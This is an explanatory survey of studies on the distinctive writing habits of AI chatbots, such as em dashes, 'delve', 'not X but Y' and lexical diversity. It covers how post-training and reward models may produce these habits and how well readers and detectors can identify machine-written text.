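In July 2026, The Economist published a test of chatbots then in use. Its journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok machine-made summaries of the magazine's articles and asked them to write the articles without searching the web. They compared 55,940 sentences, or 1.2 million words, by chatbots and people. Because the magazine's strong house style makes it an odd baseline, they also compared the chatbots' writing with journalism from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and with hit novels from 1950 to 2022.

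The chatbots wrote longer sentences than people and rarely broke up a paragraph with a short one. They used more words with Latin endings, more scientific terms such as "methodology" and more nominalisations, and Gemini and Claude used such words especially often. They used fewer commas and semicolons than people, and hardly any brackets. The Economist attributes part of this to the length of the sentences and part to the lack of quotations from experts. The lack of quotations may be an effect of the test, because a chatbot with only a summary and no web access can't quote anyone without making up the quotation.

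"And" was the chatbots' most overused word. This seems to conflict with *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which found that conjunctions were more typical of human papers. Genre may explain some of the difference. Another reason may be that "and" can join either words and phrases or whole clauses. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, GPT-4o used it far more often than people did to join words and phrases, but less often to join clauses.

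The Economist also counted "not X but Y", "not only X but also Y" and the rule of three. ChatGPT and Claude used more of these per 1,000 sentences than people, Gemini or Grok did. Counting by the sentence exaggerates the gap a little, since a long sentence has more room for a rhetorical device than a short one. Claude was the only chatbot that used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used the fewest in the test.

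### The em dash and the choice of baseline

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, usually ten per model. He counted the em dashes in these essays and in eight published human essays.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 |
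| Human essays (average of eight) | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Two Llama models | 0 |

The human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 dashes per 1,000 words, and one had a higher rate than any of the models. With only eight essays, the average might have been quite different if Freeburg had picked other authors.

Ordinary web pages use far fewer em dashes. The Pew Research Center counted 0.58 per 1,000 words on English pages from early 2023, when few people were publishing chatbot text. GPT-5.4 therefore used dashes at more than twice the rate of those pages but less than half the rate of the essayists. People who mostly read websites and people who mostly read literary essays could reasonably disagree about whether GPT-5.4 overuses the dash.

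The user's instructions also affect how often models use dashes. Freeburg repeated the experiment but asked for flowing prose without headings, bullet points, bold type or lists. The rate in Claude Opus 4.6's essays fell from 9.1 to 0.2 dashes per 1,000 words, although he had not mentioned dashes. GPT-4.1's rate hardly changed.

In the same experiment, Freeburg also counted formatting. By default, GPT-4.1 produced about six headings, bullet points, bold phrases or numbered items per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 produced none. When he asked for plain prose, no model used any formatting except Claude Haiku 3.5, which used a little. Heavy formatting may therefore depend as much on the user's request as on the model. Freeburg did not count formatting in the human essays, so his figures only compare models with one another.

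### "Rather than" and its relatives

Negative parallelism belongs to a large family of patterns that define a thing by what it is not, including "X rather than Y" and "X, not Y". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied these patterns in their own field, computational linguistics, after growing tired of them as reviewers. They gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked for complete papers.

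| Author of the 200 papers | "rather than" per 1,000 words | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words | Papers with "rather than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.62 | 0.22 | 200 |
| GPT-6 | 1.98 | 1.23 | 200 |

GPT-4o, which wrote "tapestry" 155 times as often as people, did not overuse "rather than". The newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 used it 15 to 18 times as often as the original authors. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also used it more than human authors did in 2019, though less than GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Tülu 3, a small open model based on Llama, did not overuse it. The same divide may extend beyond science, since Graphite's study of web articles, which Zamaraeva and colleagues cite, found that GPT-6 Astra used such corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as people.

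The gap for "X, not Y" is probably larger than it looks. The researchers searched for the pattern with software, which also catches commas before "not" in unrelated sentences. In samples of the matches, only 38% from the 2019 papers were real examples, compared with 94% from 2026, so the search inflated the older human rate more than the recent one.

"Rather than" is a weak clue to who wrote a paper, even though GPT-6's rate was 18 times the human one. Of the 200 human papers, 60 contained the phrase at least once, so finding it in a paper from 2019 would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran the same test on 200 papers from 2026, and 187 of the original versions already contained the phrase. For such papers the ratio is about 1.1, so the phrase is almost no evidence that a model wrote them. Many of the 2026 authors probably had a model's help, so this group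 is not a purely human baseline.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* also reports more negations in machine versions of scientific text. However, its measures of vocabulary and sentence structure only weakly distinguished human from machine text. Given one of each, a program using these measures would pick the machine text about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Variety within a passage and sameness across passages

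In an August 2026 study, Shan and colleagues collected 45,000 texts: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and short stories from Reddit. People wrote about 5,000 of them, and eight open models wrote the rest. The researchers took 14 measurements of each text, including sentence length, punctuation and readability. Most were useful for some models or kinds of text and useless for others. Two were consistently informative, and both concern how words are distributed in a text.

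Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. An eight-word passage that uses five different words has a diversity of 5/8, or 0.625. Entropy measures how evenly the passage spreads its length over those words:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the passage that word w takes up, and the sum runs over all the different words. If one word fills four of the eight places and four other words fill one place each, the entropy is 2 bits. If three words appear twice each and two words once each, the diversity is still 0.625, but the entropy rises to 2.25 bits because the words are spread more evenly. In ordinary prose, a writer who keeps repeating the same few words will score low on both measures.

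On average, the machine texts scored one standard deviation higher than the human texts on entropy and two standard deviations higher on lexical diversity. Text length alone could produce such a gap, because longer texts repeat common words more, which lowers their diversity. Shan and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts of similar length, and diversity was still the most useful measure.

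The pattern has exceptions. A simple classifier using all 14 measures was right 92% to 99% of the time for seven of the eight models, but only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's largest open model. In a smaller test of two commercial models, it was right 82% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4 mini, and entropy was no longer among the five most useful measures for either. Lexical diversity has held up better, though it too may be a weaker sign in newer models.

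The result reverses over large collections of text. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared eight million words by various models with eight million words by people. The models used about 46,000 different words and the people about 123,000. The models also repeated whole phrases more, and wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 in the human collection. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* (2025) cites a related finding that models repeat the same sequences of word classes (such as article, adjective, noun) more than people do.

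The two results are compatible because a chatbot passage can avoid repeating itself while drawing on the same stock of words as thousands of other chatbot passages. Massaro's human texts may have covered a wider range of subjects, which would exaggerate the gap in vocabulary. Misspellings are less likely to explain the gap, because the difference in repeated phrases remained after he excluded everything that occurred only once.

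### Text that a machine only edited

Shan and colleagues also had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts using 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this" and requests to fix the grammar or make the text longer, and analysed 273,420 edited versions. Lexical diversity rose a little but entropy fell slightly, whereas both should have risen a little if editing were a milder form of generation.

The biggest reported effect was a steep fall in lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as "river" but not "of". This is hard to accept as it stands, because the paper's own breakdown shows small rises in density for almost every type of edit. The finding that editing and generation leave different traces doesn't depend on this result. The 14 measures separated edited texts from generated ones almost perfectly, but were much worse at separating edited texts from the human originals.

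Individual words changed more noticeably. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human ones, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" six times, while "hence" became rarer. Even so, Wikipedia's editors may be right to reject "consequently" as a sign of AI, since a person who uses it may simply have learned it at school.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the researchers asked models for minimal edits, the edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and raised adjectives by 40% to 87%. People who revised their own work typically changed the share of any class of word by less than 5%. The lost pronouns were mostly first-person, so an essay that argued from the writer's experience ends up sounding like a report.

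### How the famous markers fare

The table applies these results to the signs readers talk about. "Some models" means at least one model overuses the marker and at least one does not. "Untested" means none of the studies above compared how often the marker appears in chatbot and human text.

| Marker | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "-ing" clauses | Supported | Two to five times the human rate in the post-trained models of 2024; newer models also exceed students and experts |
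| Other verbs in place of "is" | Supported | Experts used "be" more than four models, according to Colando and colleagues |
| Long sentences with few short ones between them | Supported | All four chatbots, but only in news articles (The Economist) |
| Em dash | Some models | Many in GPT-4.1 and Claude, few in recent ChatGPT, none in Llama |
| Negative parallelism | Some models | Recent ChatGPT and Claude models, but not GPT-4o or Tülu 3 |
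| Rule of three | Some models | ChatGPT and Claude, in a count that included other devices |
| Bold type, headings, lists | Some models | Common in GPT-4.1 by default and absent from GPT-5.4; no human count |
| "underscore", "intricate" | Some models | Over 100 times the human rate in GPT-4o; no similar count for the newest models |
| "delve", "tapestry" | True once | "Tapestry" was at 155 times the human rate in GPT-4o; by 2026 "delve" had gone and "tapestry" was rarer |
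| "load-bearing", "seam", "the shape of" | Untested | |
| "Here's the kicker" and similar openers | Untested | Short, punchy statements of any kind were rare in the chatbots' news articles |
| Inflated importance, vague "experts" | Untested | |
| New names for the same thing | Untested | High lexical diversity would fit, but has other possible causes |

The "-ing" category in Biber's list covers every present participial clause, including harmless ones such as "Smiling at the crowd, she sat down." Readers object mainly to the ones that end a sentence by telling them what a fact means, and none of these studies counted those separately.

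### Why readers miss many of the largest differences

Readers notice rare words, so a single "tapestry" stands out in a news story. Nominalisations are ordinary words like "expansion", and any page contains several. To notice that a text has twice as many as normal, a reader would have to know the normal number and keep count. GPT-4o used nominalisations more often than the human author in perhaps nine out of ten pairs of passages, yet no single example would look odd.

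Many of the other differences are features that appear less often in machine text. The studies found fewer passives, pronouns, commas, brackets and quotations, but readers can't easily notice what is missing. Wikipedia's editors noticed the missing "is" because chatbots replace it with conspicuous wording such as "serves as" or "boasts".

Other differences appear only across many texts. A single chatbot essay has a varied vocabulary, but Massaro measured a narrow stock of words across many essays. Teachers who mark thirty essays on one topic, or editors who patrol an encyclopedia, are more likely to notice this, though they may find it easier to say that the texts feel the same than to say why.

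A marker also has to be easy to pass on. Readers can quote "it's not X, it's Y" in a joke or put it on a list, but they can't do that with an entropy one standard deviation above average. The trailing "-ing" clause is the main overlap between readers' lists and researchers' counts. Wikipedia's editors picked it out by eye, and participial clauses have the highest rate ratio of the grammatical habits that Reinhart and colleagues single out in GPT-4o.

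## Why do models develop these habits?

The base versions of Llama used most grammatical features about as often as people do, while the tuned versions overused several of them. That suggests the habits come from post-training, but post-training has several stages, and a habit may also come from the text the model first learned from. Companies say little about their training data or their raters, so outsiders mostly study open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage.

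### What each step could add

Developers choose the text for pre-training, so adding millions of old novels or advertisements would shift a model's style. But pre-training alone should leave a model using a word about as often as the word appears in that text, so it doesn't easily explain why a model would use a word 100 times as often as people do.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Chatbots now write many of these examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the developers of one version of Olmo 3, an open model family, took about 2.3 million examples from two other models. Any writing habit of those two models could pass into Olmo.

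Developers usually train the chatbot on human ratings next. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. In direct preference optimisation, they train the chatbot directly to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones. Either way, a word or layout that is more common in the chosen answers can become more common in the chatbot's, even if no rater noticed it.

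Automatic graders, such as reward models or chatbots given a list of criteria, can replace human raters altogether. Because a grader may score a huge number of answers, a slight bias in its scores can have a large effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in widely used reward models to quirks in the ratings data, which ordinary training then magnifies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that some reward models favour the writing style of particular model families, so a chatbot with that style may earn high scores for its answers regardless of their quality.

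### A person, a base model and a chatbot continue the same text

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (May 2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues directly tested what post-training adds. They took the openings of human-written news articles, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and scientific abstracts, and compared three continuations of each: the author's own, one from a base model and one from the post-trained version of the same model. They kept only machine continuations within 20% of the human one's length, since length affects many measures of style.

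They first measured how much of each continuation already existed, word for word, in a large collection of public text from before 2023, when there was little chatbot prose. For every word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that occurs anywhere in the collection. The overlap density is the average length of those runs:

overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ... + ℓ_N) / N

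Here N is the number of words and ℓ₁ is the length of the run that starts at the first word. If the text is "the cat sat quietly" and the collection contains "the cat sat" but never "sat quietly", the runs have lengths 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the density is 7/4, or 1.75. If the collection contained the whole text, the density would be 2.5.

In all five kinds of text, the human continuations overlapped most with the collection, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models'. The gap between people and base models is not very informative, because some of the human texts may be in the collection. The gap between base and post-trained models is more informative, because neither had that advantage over the other. This gap was smaller for opinion pieces. A phrase can be a cliché among chatbots and still be uncommon in older human text, so chatbot prose can seem full of clichés despite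 its lower overlap.

The researchers then ran the continuations through several detectors. Pangram, the most accurate in their tests, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts as machine-written and 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, didn't show this pattern, but it also often flagged human writing. The base models were not better writers. In a sample of 50 openings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the post-trained continuation more fluent than the base one about 94% of the time.

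Anand and colleagues point out a flaw in their comparison. They gave the base models plain text to continue but gave the post-trained models instructions in a chat format, so some of the difference might come from the format. When they gave both versions of three models the same plain text, the post-trained versions still had detection rates 31 to 90 percentage points higher. Format therefore explains only part of the difference. They also found that part of the style corresponds to a consistent difference between the numbers computed inside a post-trained model and those computed inside its base version. These results don't show which step of post-training is responsible.

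### Following one pattern through the steps

Researchers have followed negative parallelism through training more closely than any other marker. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, suggests that models pick it up from advertising copy and motivational posts on the web, and that raters then reward it because it sounds confident. He acknowledges that he inferred both causes without testing them. His counts for three Claude models fit the idea of a persuasive habit. In speeches, the models used the pattern 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of genres he tested.

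*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) investigated what causes the Mandarin version of the pattern, *bushi X, ershi Y*, which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. In five families of open models, the pattern was more common after training on example answers than before it. In the two families also tested after direct preference optimisation, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it became more common again. This is consistent with the ratings data for those families, in which the preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely, respectively, to contain the pattern than the rejected ones.

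The pattern became more common with training, but ten of the twelve open models still used it less than people did, so these results don't reproduce the overuse. Peng and colleagues caution that they only observed finished models. To show that a training step causes the rise, someone would have to train the same model twice and change only that step.

One experiment tested whether automatic graders, called reward models, prefer the phrasing "not X, but Y". Researchers took answers containing it and made two edited versions, one with "Y, not X" and one with only Y. Three of the five reward models scored the original above the reordered version in 68% to 77% of the cases where the scores differed. This preference held even when the context didn't call for a correction. A fourth model showed a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reordered version.

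Chatbots acting as judges had similar preferences. When the correction was unneeded, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original "not X but Y" wording an average score of 0.63 against a version with only Y, where 0.5 is a tie. GPT-6.1 was almost neutral at 0.52. Neither judge favoured the pattern more when the context called for a correction. One answer claimed that Lionel Messi's World Cup title mattered not because he finally won but because it completed his redemption, although nobody had suggested the first reading. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. Training a chatbot on such scores would probably teach it to correct misunderstandings that nobody has.

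### Different data, different habits

The same training step can have different effects depending on the data. Karouzos and colleagues tracked how much 16 answers to the same question varied in meaning throughout the training of several Olmo 3 models.

| Model | Variety lost with example answers | Lost with preference optimisation | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 62% | 4% | 38% |
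| Olmo 3 Instruct | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (six versions) | Step skipped | Step skipped | 93% |

The percentages are relative to the base model's variety. Think and Instruct both went through a final round of reinforcement learning that changed little overall. Think learned from the narrow set of examples written by two models. Instruct learned from a broader set, but it started from a copy of Think that had already lost most of its variety, so the difference between the two can't be attributed to the examples alone. The RL-Zero models skipped both steps and learned only from rewards, mostly for solving maths and coding problems correctly or for following instructions. Their variety hardly fell, which suggests that rewards don't necessarily make a model uniform.

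The meanings became more alike, but the wording stayed as varied or became more varied. For short stories, the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This fits the high lexical diversity that Shan and colleagues found in individual chatbot texts. It also suggests that a chatbot's answers can feel interchangeable for reasons a list of suspicious words would miss.

Differences in training data may also explain why each company's chatbot has its own mannerisms. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures. The models were most alike in the general content of their answers and least alike in how they opened and closed them. In two training pipelines the researchers traced step by step, each model's conventions appeared when it was trained on example answers, and later steps strengthened some and weakened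 others. From 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on most of the measures that changed, while different models moved further apart.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. This is the best-documented origin of a verbal habit, though few lists of AI signs include the word "goblin".

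OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed, since a single "little goblin" in an answer did no harm.

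The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time, staff found them concentrated in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they therefore used the word nearly 80 times as often as other answers.

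The instructions alone could have explained that, but mentions had also been rising from one model to the next. OpenAI's staff compared answers from the model's reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problem that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the playful prose of the Nerdy personality, accidentally tended to give the creature answers higher scores. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

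The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins rose there during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's answers then reinforced the habit. Developers use some of a model's answers as examples in later training, so the next model learned to mention goblins more often. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

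OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of creatures rose again even though that model never offered the personality. The company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning goblins.

Outsiders can't check this account, but OpenAI could examine its rewards, training data and users' conversations together, which no outside study of "delve" or the em dash could do. The evidence is weakest for the loop, because OpenAI showed that the example answers contained goblins but didn't report training a model without them to see whether the habit disappeared.

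### Four explanations of "delve"

Plain copying from training text can't account for ChatGPT-3.5's overuse of words like "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) studied 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts. They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they counted the words in the kinds of text it probably includes, such as Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts. The words were far rarer there than in abstracts written by ChatGPT.

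They then compared Llama 2 before and after post-training. ChatGPT's abstracts and human ones were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the tuned version. This again points to post-training, though word choice is only one of many things that can make a text predictable.

The second explanation is that raters prefer answers containing these words. Juzek and Ward first asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without them. The result was inconclusive, and when "delve" was in the first sentence, people tended to choose the other abstract. By then the word was notorious, so raters who worked before ChatGPT came out may have reacted differently.

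In a second attempt, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), by Juzek and Ward, chose its words by comparing how the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model finished 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3. Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the words the tuned version overused, and the other had few. They left out "delve" and other notorious words.

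Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They discarded 187 for failing attention checks, rushing or rating too few pairs. The rest chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. That preference is small, but the theory doesn't require a large one, because training can turn a slight but consistent preference into a strong habit.

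However, the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0% when it should test against 50%. By its figures, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in eight. The preference is plausible, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

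A third explanation is that models pick up these words from the raters' own English. On this view, "delve" is more common in Nigerian English, for example, and raters there chose answers that sounded natural to them. The idea spread widely in 2024, and some East African writers complain that readers mistake their formal English for a chatbot's. Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples English from many countries, and found no variety in which they were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words. In biomedical abstracts from 2020, "delve" occurred about 0.6 times per million words, so a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference.

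The rater experiment can't settle the matter either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward also mention the raters' youth and the nature of the work. People from any country who skim unfamiliar texts for little pay may take an impressive word as a sign of quality.

The last explanation is that people tend to rate familiar text more highly, so training on their ratings concentrates a model on its most typical answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits this account to Zhang and colleagues and links it to the way chatbots keep reusing names such as Elara and Elias. It also cites a study by Liu, which found that training on example answers preserves variety while preference optimisation reduces it. Karouzos and colleagues found that the effect depends on the data.

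Researchers have measured the loss of variety well, but it is a poor explanation for "delve", because a drift towards typical wording should favour common words and "delve" was rare. It better explains stock plots and characters, where training takes a choice that is slightly more likely than the rest and makes it much more likely.

### Where the em dash comes from

The em dash has attracted even more theories, partly because its history is odd. Sean Goedecke reports in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5 hardly used it, GPT-4o used it about ten times as much, and GPT-4.1 used it more still. He uses that history to reject the popular theory that the dash suits any program that predicts one word at a time by leaving open how the sentence will continue, since GPT-3.5 also wrote that way.

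Goedecke prefers to attribute chatbots' dashes to old books in their training data. The dash was most common in English around 1860. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If the scanned books were older than the pirated ones that companies had used before, the models would have seen more dashes. He calls this largely speculation and admits that it fails if OpenAI started scanning earlier. He also wonders why, if old books are the cause, chatbots don't otherwise sound like *Moby-Dick*.

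Goedecke also tested the regional explanation by counting dashes in a collection of Nigerian English. The table compares his figures with those from Freeburg's experiment. The counts come from different collections, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Text | Dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 0.2 |
| English since the 1950s | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| English around 1860 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 |
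| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |

Raters who wrote like the Nigerian sample would not have favoured dashes out of habit, so the regional explanation looks wrong for this marker. A model that learned English entirely from the books of 1860 would use about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, which is close to GPT-4o's rate but only a third of GPT-4.1's. Old books might have started the habit, but something else must have strengthened it.

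The same objection applies to a theory from Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist at Florida International University interviewed in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026). Ocal says that developers give higher scores to text by great authors and journalists, who use the dash constantly. He explains "delve" the same way, but he offers no test of his theory. The published essays in Freeburg's sample are the sort of writing he means, and they averaged 3.2 dashes per 1,000 words.

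Freeburg thinks the em dash habit comes from Markdown, a formatting code common in training data that uses dashes to start list items and separate sections. He argues that models learn to put a dash wherever one unit ends and another begins. On this account, when a user asks for plain prose, the headings and bullet points disappear, but the em dash remains because it is also ordinary punctuation.

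In one test, Freeburg told four models to avoid both formatting and em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.6. The habit persists in some models despite instructions, but this test doesn't show whether Markdown caused it. His comparison of a small Llama model before and after post-training is also inconclusive. The base version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned version wrote none, so post-training removed the dash in this family. Freeburg concedes that his theory is hard to refute, because a high rate can be explained by post-training amplifying the habit and a low rate by post-training suppressing it. Counting where dashes occur in real training data would be a better test.

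The most direct evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports that he told the podcaster Theo Von that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that he added, "Now I think we have too many." This would explain why the rate rose so steeply at OpenAI. It also fits the differences between companies, since Llama's developers may have made the opposite choice. But Altman didn't describe how his team did it. They might have changed the example answers, or rewarded answers that users rated highly and got more dashes as a side effect.

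## Can readers or detectors identify machine text?

Post-training gives a model writing habits that researchers can measure across thousands of texts. But even a large average difference between human and machine writing may be of little use to a teacher who has to judge whether a single essay is machine-written.

### Averages and single texts

In a study done before ChatGPT's release, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman collected profiles that people had written for dating, job and home-rental sites, and trained language models to write similar ones. They asked 1,300 people to mark faults in the profiles, without asking them to judge who had written each one. These raters found 12.7% of the machine profiles repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones.

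Machine-written profiles seemed repetitive 12.7% of the time and human-written ones 7.1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If half the profiles come from machines, a reader who blames a machine for every repetitive profile will miss 87.3% of the machine profiles, wrongly accuse 7.1% of the human writers, and be right about 53% of the time overall, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Jakesch and colleagues also looked for nonsense and pooled the judgments of two or three raters on each profile, accuracy rose only to 58.8%.

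Other markers occur in every text and differ only in amount. Shan and colleagues found that machine texts scored one standard deviation higher than human texts on entropy and two higher on lexical diversity. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best rule is to draw a line halfway between the two averages. Readers could not apply this rule by eye, but it would sort 69% of texts correctly by entropy and 84% by lexical diversity. It would mislabel about three in ten human texts as machine-written using entropy, and about one in six using lexical diversity.

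Machine text is harder to identify than comparisons of paired human and machine texts suggest. GPT-4o used more participial clauses than the human author in about nine out of ten of the pairs that Reinhart and colleagues studied. But a reader with a single passage can compare it only with a general idea of how people write, and people vary a great deal.

### Rules of thumb that mislead

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 4,600 people across six experiments. In the three main ones, they asked readers whether a person or a machine had written each profile. Readers were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much. But readers agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some rules of thumb. The researchers identified these rules by checking which features of a profile predicted readers' answers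 and which predicted who had actually written it.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | Where it was more common |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | Machine | Machine profiles |
| Grammatical mistakes | Machine | Human profiles |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | Machine | Human profiles |
| "I" and family topics | Human | No clear difference |

Readers' unsound rules for spotting machine text cancelled out their sound ones. They thought people had written 65.7% of the machine profiles that best fitted their expectations of human writing, but only 51.7% of the profiles that people had in fact written.

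The models in this experiment are long out of date, and at least one of the rules now points the other way. Long words were a sign of a human author in 2022, but the newer models that Colando and colleagues tested use longer words than students or expert statisticians do. A reader who took long words as a sign of machine text would have been wrong then but would more often be right now.

Ordinary readers are still only moderately good at identifying machine text. The Guardian's *How AI is changing language* (2026) quotes an accuracy of about 60% from Claire Hardaker, a forensic linguist at Lancaster University. Her online test, "Bot or Not?", shows each visitor 15 favourable hotel reviews drawn at random from a bank of 400. According to Lancaster University's *Text editions*, the average score in February 2026, after 589 responses, was 9.1 out of 15, or 60.7%. The Guardian's article sent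 thousands more people to the test in July, and by 20 July the average over 7,066 responses was 64.8%.

Anyone can take the test, so people interested in the subject are probably overrepresented. If visitors judge human and machine reviews equally well, they call machine reviews machine-written about 1.8 times as often as they do human reviews. If machines wrote 30% of the reviews, a visitor's verdict that a machine wrote a particular review would raise the chance that it did from 30% to 44%.

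Other tests of readers give similar or worse results. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish the work of six models from human writing. A review of such experiments, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the machine-written academic texts and 64% of the human ones. Poetry seems even harder to judge. Readers in one experiment were right 46.6% of the time and preferred the rhythm of the machine-written poems, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious book reviews.

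Readers also disagree about what to look for. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 students in Vermont and collected 11,882 warnings that Wikipedia editors had placed on articles they thought contained AI-generated text. Students tended to suspect neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors suspected enthusiastic writing. The researchers suggest that readers often react to text that doesn't suit its setting, such as an encyclopedia article that gushes or a personal message that reads like an encyclopedia. Three editors placed about 70% of the warnings, and the researchers did not check whether the warnings were correct. Still, the two groups looked for opposite signs, which are unlikely to both be reliable tests for machine text.

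Some visitors to Hardaker's test seem to be consistently better than others at judging the reviews. If every visitor had the same 64.8% chance of judging each review correctly, luck alone would give the scores a variance of about 3.4, but the actual variance is 5.0.

### Five readers who could tell

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) looked for readers who can identify machine text. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had a model write an article of similar length with the same title and subtitle for each one. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Readers saw the 300 articles without titles, in five rounds of 60, judged whether each was machine-written,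 and explained each judgment in a paragraph.

Four readers who never used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, judged only the first round. They identified 56.7% of the machine articles but also labeled about half of the human articles as machine-written, which is close to guessing. Five others, mostly editors and proofreaders who used chatbots daily or weekly, judged all five rounds. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro that they took for human work. These five had no training and never learned which answers were right.

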